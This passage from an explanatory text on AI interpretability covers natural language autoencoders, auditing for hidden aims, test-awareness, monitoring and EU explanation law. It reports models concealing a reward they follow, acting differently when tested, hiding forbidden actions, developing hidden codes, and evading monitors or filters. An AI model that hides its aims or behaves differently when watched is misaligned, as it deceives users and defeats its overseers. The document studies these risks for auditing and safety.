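Both modules start as copies of the language model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one where *h* was recorded. The copies can't read activations without training, so the researchers first trained them on examples. They took activations from the ends of text snippets and had Claude Opus 4.5 write down what a model reading each snippet would probably be using to predict the next token. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this training, an NLA recovered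 about 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

The main training then improves both modules together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent to reduce the error. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. This is the same kind of training as the policy gradient in the previous section, but it rewards low error instead of profit. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its starting point. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

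The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the prepared examples, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The two modules could also develop a hidden code, in which the wording carries information that a reader would miss. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The prepared examples may have created another problem, because they contain another model's guesses about what the activations represent.

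### What the descriptions revealed

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a large model from 2026, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to far more often than other foreign languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. This kind of result is probably the most useful to a company, because the descriptions led to a cause that engineers could check and fix.

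In another experiment, closer to the problem of profit, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the descriptions.

The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect, which suggests that the description had captured something that influenced the answer. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

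The tool also helped in the auditing game, where the auditor was now another AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers trained the NLA and a comparison SAE on general text without the invented documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

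NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, while SAEs did not help in either case. But when agents had only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents, they found those documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the NLA added nothing. These agents also did better than those with all the data, apparently because the agents with more data spent most of their effort on the wrong stage of training.

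Several details make the success rate hard to generalise. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model that had read the invented documents, so it already contained knowledge of them. The same would be true in a real audit of such a model, but the result doesn't show that an NLA could express an aim that no text had described. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular habits, such as the chocolate, without mentioning reward models. The researchers had also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They checked the new rules against their own judgement of 22 reports before grading the rest, but an independent grader would be more convincing.

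### Invented details

In one test, Opus 4.6 had to continue a rhyming couplet about someone who grabs a carrot. The description correctly suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". It also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt.

Such invented claims are common, and further training did not make them less frequent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were more often right than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to be used to identify individual errors.

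These checks cover only claims about the prompt, which anyone can read. If a description includes the claim that a sales assistant is trying to take advantage of a hurried customer, there is no text to compare it with. An auditor should treat that claim as a lead rather than as sufficient evidence, and could test it, for example, by removing the signs of hurry from the conversation and checking whether the assistant's advice changes.

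Auditors can also use interpretability to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that behaves differently in tests could give fair advice to an auditor and worse advice to customers. Anthropic took descriptions at 50 random tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation if any of them clearly referred to an evaluation. This was the case in 26% of conversations for a popular set of coding problems, 16% for a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, and under 1% of ordinary conversations. In the destructive-actions test, the model never mentioned being tested.

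The comparison is more informative than the percentages, because with 50 descriptions per conversation, even a grader that wrongly flagged only one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of conversations. The method can also miss obvious cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found less recognition than the model had openly expressed, because few of the randomly chosen tokens came from the passage where the model expressed it.

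An auditor could also ask the model whether the conversation looked like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work. They prefer NLAs because a direct question could prompt the model to look for clues it hadn't considered, and because a deceptive model might lie. Both reasons are plausible, but the second favors NLAs only if a verbalizer made from the same model would be more honest, which the researchers say is just a possibility.

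### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs less compute. It reads out words that correspond to the concepts in an intermediate activation. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, which show how quickly each number in one list changes as each number in another changes. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions. In October 2026, Anthropic described a refinement called the J++ lens, which sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a table for each cluster, and combines the tables using learned weights that mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. It also calculates the gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind RelP.

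The J++ lens is still one linear formula per layer, so it takes far less computation than writing a paragraph about each activation. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the earlier versions did. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary.

### Describing a state is different from dividing up an output

Neither tool attributes an output to specific components. Suppose an NLA describes the residual stream just before a shopping assistant recommends a product, and the description mentions a customer in a hurry. The description doesn't show which heads or MLPs supplied this information, or whether later layers used it to choose the product. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that they can't even tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write a given claim.

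A researcher could also edit the description, as in the experiment with odd numbers, and measure how the recommendation changes. This would show the effect of one direction in the stream. To find out which heads wrote that direction, the researcher would still have to patch or ablate them.

NLAs also depend on the model's ability to write. A ranking network that outputs only scores can't become a verbalizer the way a language model can, because a copy of it would start with no ability to produce text. For such a network, probes and SAEs are more practical.

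### Monitoring a system in use

A monitor checks a system's behaviour while people are using it. Reading the output is the simplest method and probably the best for many commercial problems. For example, a company worried about false claims in sales pitches can compare the pitches with its product database. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that too.

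Written reasoning may be becoming less useful for monitoring models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its steps. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model does more of its reasoning in its activations, a monitor that reads only text will miss more of it.

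Compute limits how much of a model's internal activity a monitor can read. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing the activation at each token of a 200-token answer would take about 100,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A linear probe takes almost no compute to run, but it detects only what it was trained to detect from labelled examples.

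According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors its deployed models using tools that translate internal activity into text, though these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. A company that trains its model based on a monitor's warnings risks teaching the model to evade the monitor, much as Williams and colleagues' booking model learned to get around a text filter.

### Why the laboratories changed their priorities

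Lindsey's update, from December 2026, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team no longer puts most of its effort into a full account of how networks work. The team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Besides the decline of written reasoning, Lindsey mentions a growing number of incidents that need investigating, including attacks by AI systems on real computers and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what information a model was using when it acted. An attribution graph of every step would show this in principle, but a rough description available the same day may be more useful.

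This is a large change from the hopes of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. Google DeepMind's team had changed course a year before Anthropic's announcement. Nanda, who leads that team, now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him.

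In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) at DeepMind recommend "method minimalism", which would suit most companies. It means starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. The team also suggests a time limit for open-ended exploration.

Judging methods by measurable tasks, as the team does, can go wrong in the same way as tuning a system for profit. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the new approach, warns that the more researchers optimise for a substitute task, the further it may drift from the goal it stands for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more hostile and objects to judging the field's tools by whether they improve a chosen measure. A shop would have this problem if it judged an explanation by whether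 acting on it raised next month's sales, because an explanation that revealed dishonest selling would score badly.

One argument for continuing to reverse-engineer networks comes from the history of science. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be used, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of theirs. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives smaller examples from AI. An early attribution method helped its inventors design a leading image classifier in 2013, and the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for some language models. These examples show that basic research can have practical uses, but not that a full account of a large network is achievable.

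Monitors and probes can find problems in a network, but they cannot show an auditor that it has no others. A complete and verified account of the network's computation could do that, at least in principle, which is a reason to keep working on one even if it takes much longer than a company can wait.

### Explaining decisions to customers and regulators

EU law mostly requires explanations in terms people can use. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions that significantly affect them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to an Austrian case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually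 applied to their data. It said that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but that a complex formula would not be.

The order in which a shop lists phone chargers is unlikely to count as such a decision. However, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, to state the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some matter more than others. The AI Act includes a right to an explanation for people affected by certain high-risk systems, including some used in lending and hiring. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

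A component score seldom supplies any of this. A rejected borrower learns nothing useful from being told that removing head 9.9 would have raised their score by 0.4. The head may not correspond to any criterion a person would recognise. The lender can give a better answer without looking inside the network, by rerunning the application with a higher income or one fewer missed payment and reporting whether the decision changes. This is the kind of comparison the court described.

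A written scoring formula like X's is more useful for understanding a platform's general criteria than a map of the transformer's heads, but people at the company would still have to explain why they chose the formula's weights.

Looking inside a network can help an investigator who doesn't know which input to change. If a probe found that a lending network represents applicants' age, the investigator could look for inputs that reveal age indirectly, such as the year someone finished school, and change them to measure their effect on decisions. The probe alone would not prove that the network uses age.

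A firm that chooses its own explanation has an interest in the result. Outside access would let other people repeat the analysis with different prompts, replacement values and controls. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to pay for yearly independent audits and lets regulators demand explanations of how their algorithms work. The auditing game suggests that outside auditors should give high priority to getting access to training records. For a profit-tuned system, these would include the business measure used in training, the examples that scored well on it, and the results of experiments on customers.

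### What no current method can establish

Existing tools can't fully explain a large network. SAEs and NLAs both leave part of each activation unexplained, and an NLA's descriptions cover one layer at a time and include false details.

Nor can they prove that a network lacks a particular aim. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a sales assistant has a hidden aim, and uses a method that would find it in 15% of attempts and never raises a false alarm. If one attempt finds nothing, the probability becomes

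0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) = 46%

After ten independent failures, it would be 16%. Real attempts with the same NLA are not independent, because they miss the same things. In the auditing game, an NLA trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models, and repeating the audit with it would not have helped. The 15% comes from a model that researchers built for the test, and the rate for an aim that arose from sales data could be much lower.

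Attributing a system's output to specific parts cannot show whether a company earned its profit fairly. Suppose researchers proved that one group of neurons detects customers in a hurry and moves expensive products up the list. If those products also arrive sooner, some customers may be glad to pay more. Whether the practice is fair depends on what the company told them, what cheaper options they could easily have found, and whether they would have chosen the same product with more time. The company can investigate some of these questions by changing what it discloses, but people still have to decide how much disclosure it owes its customers.
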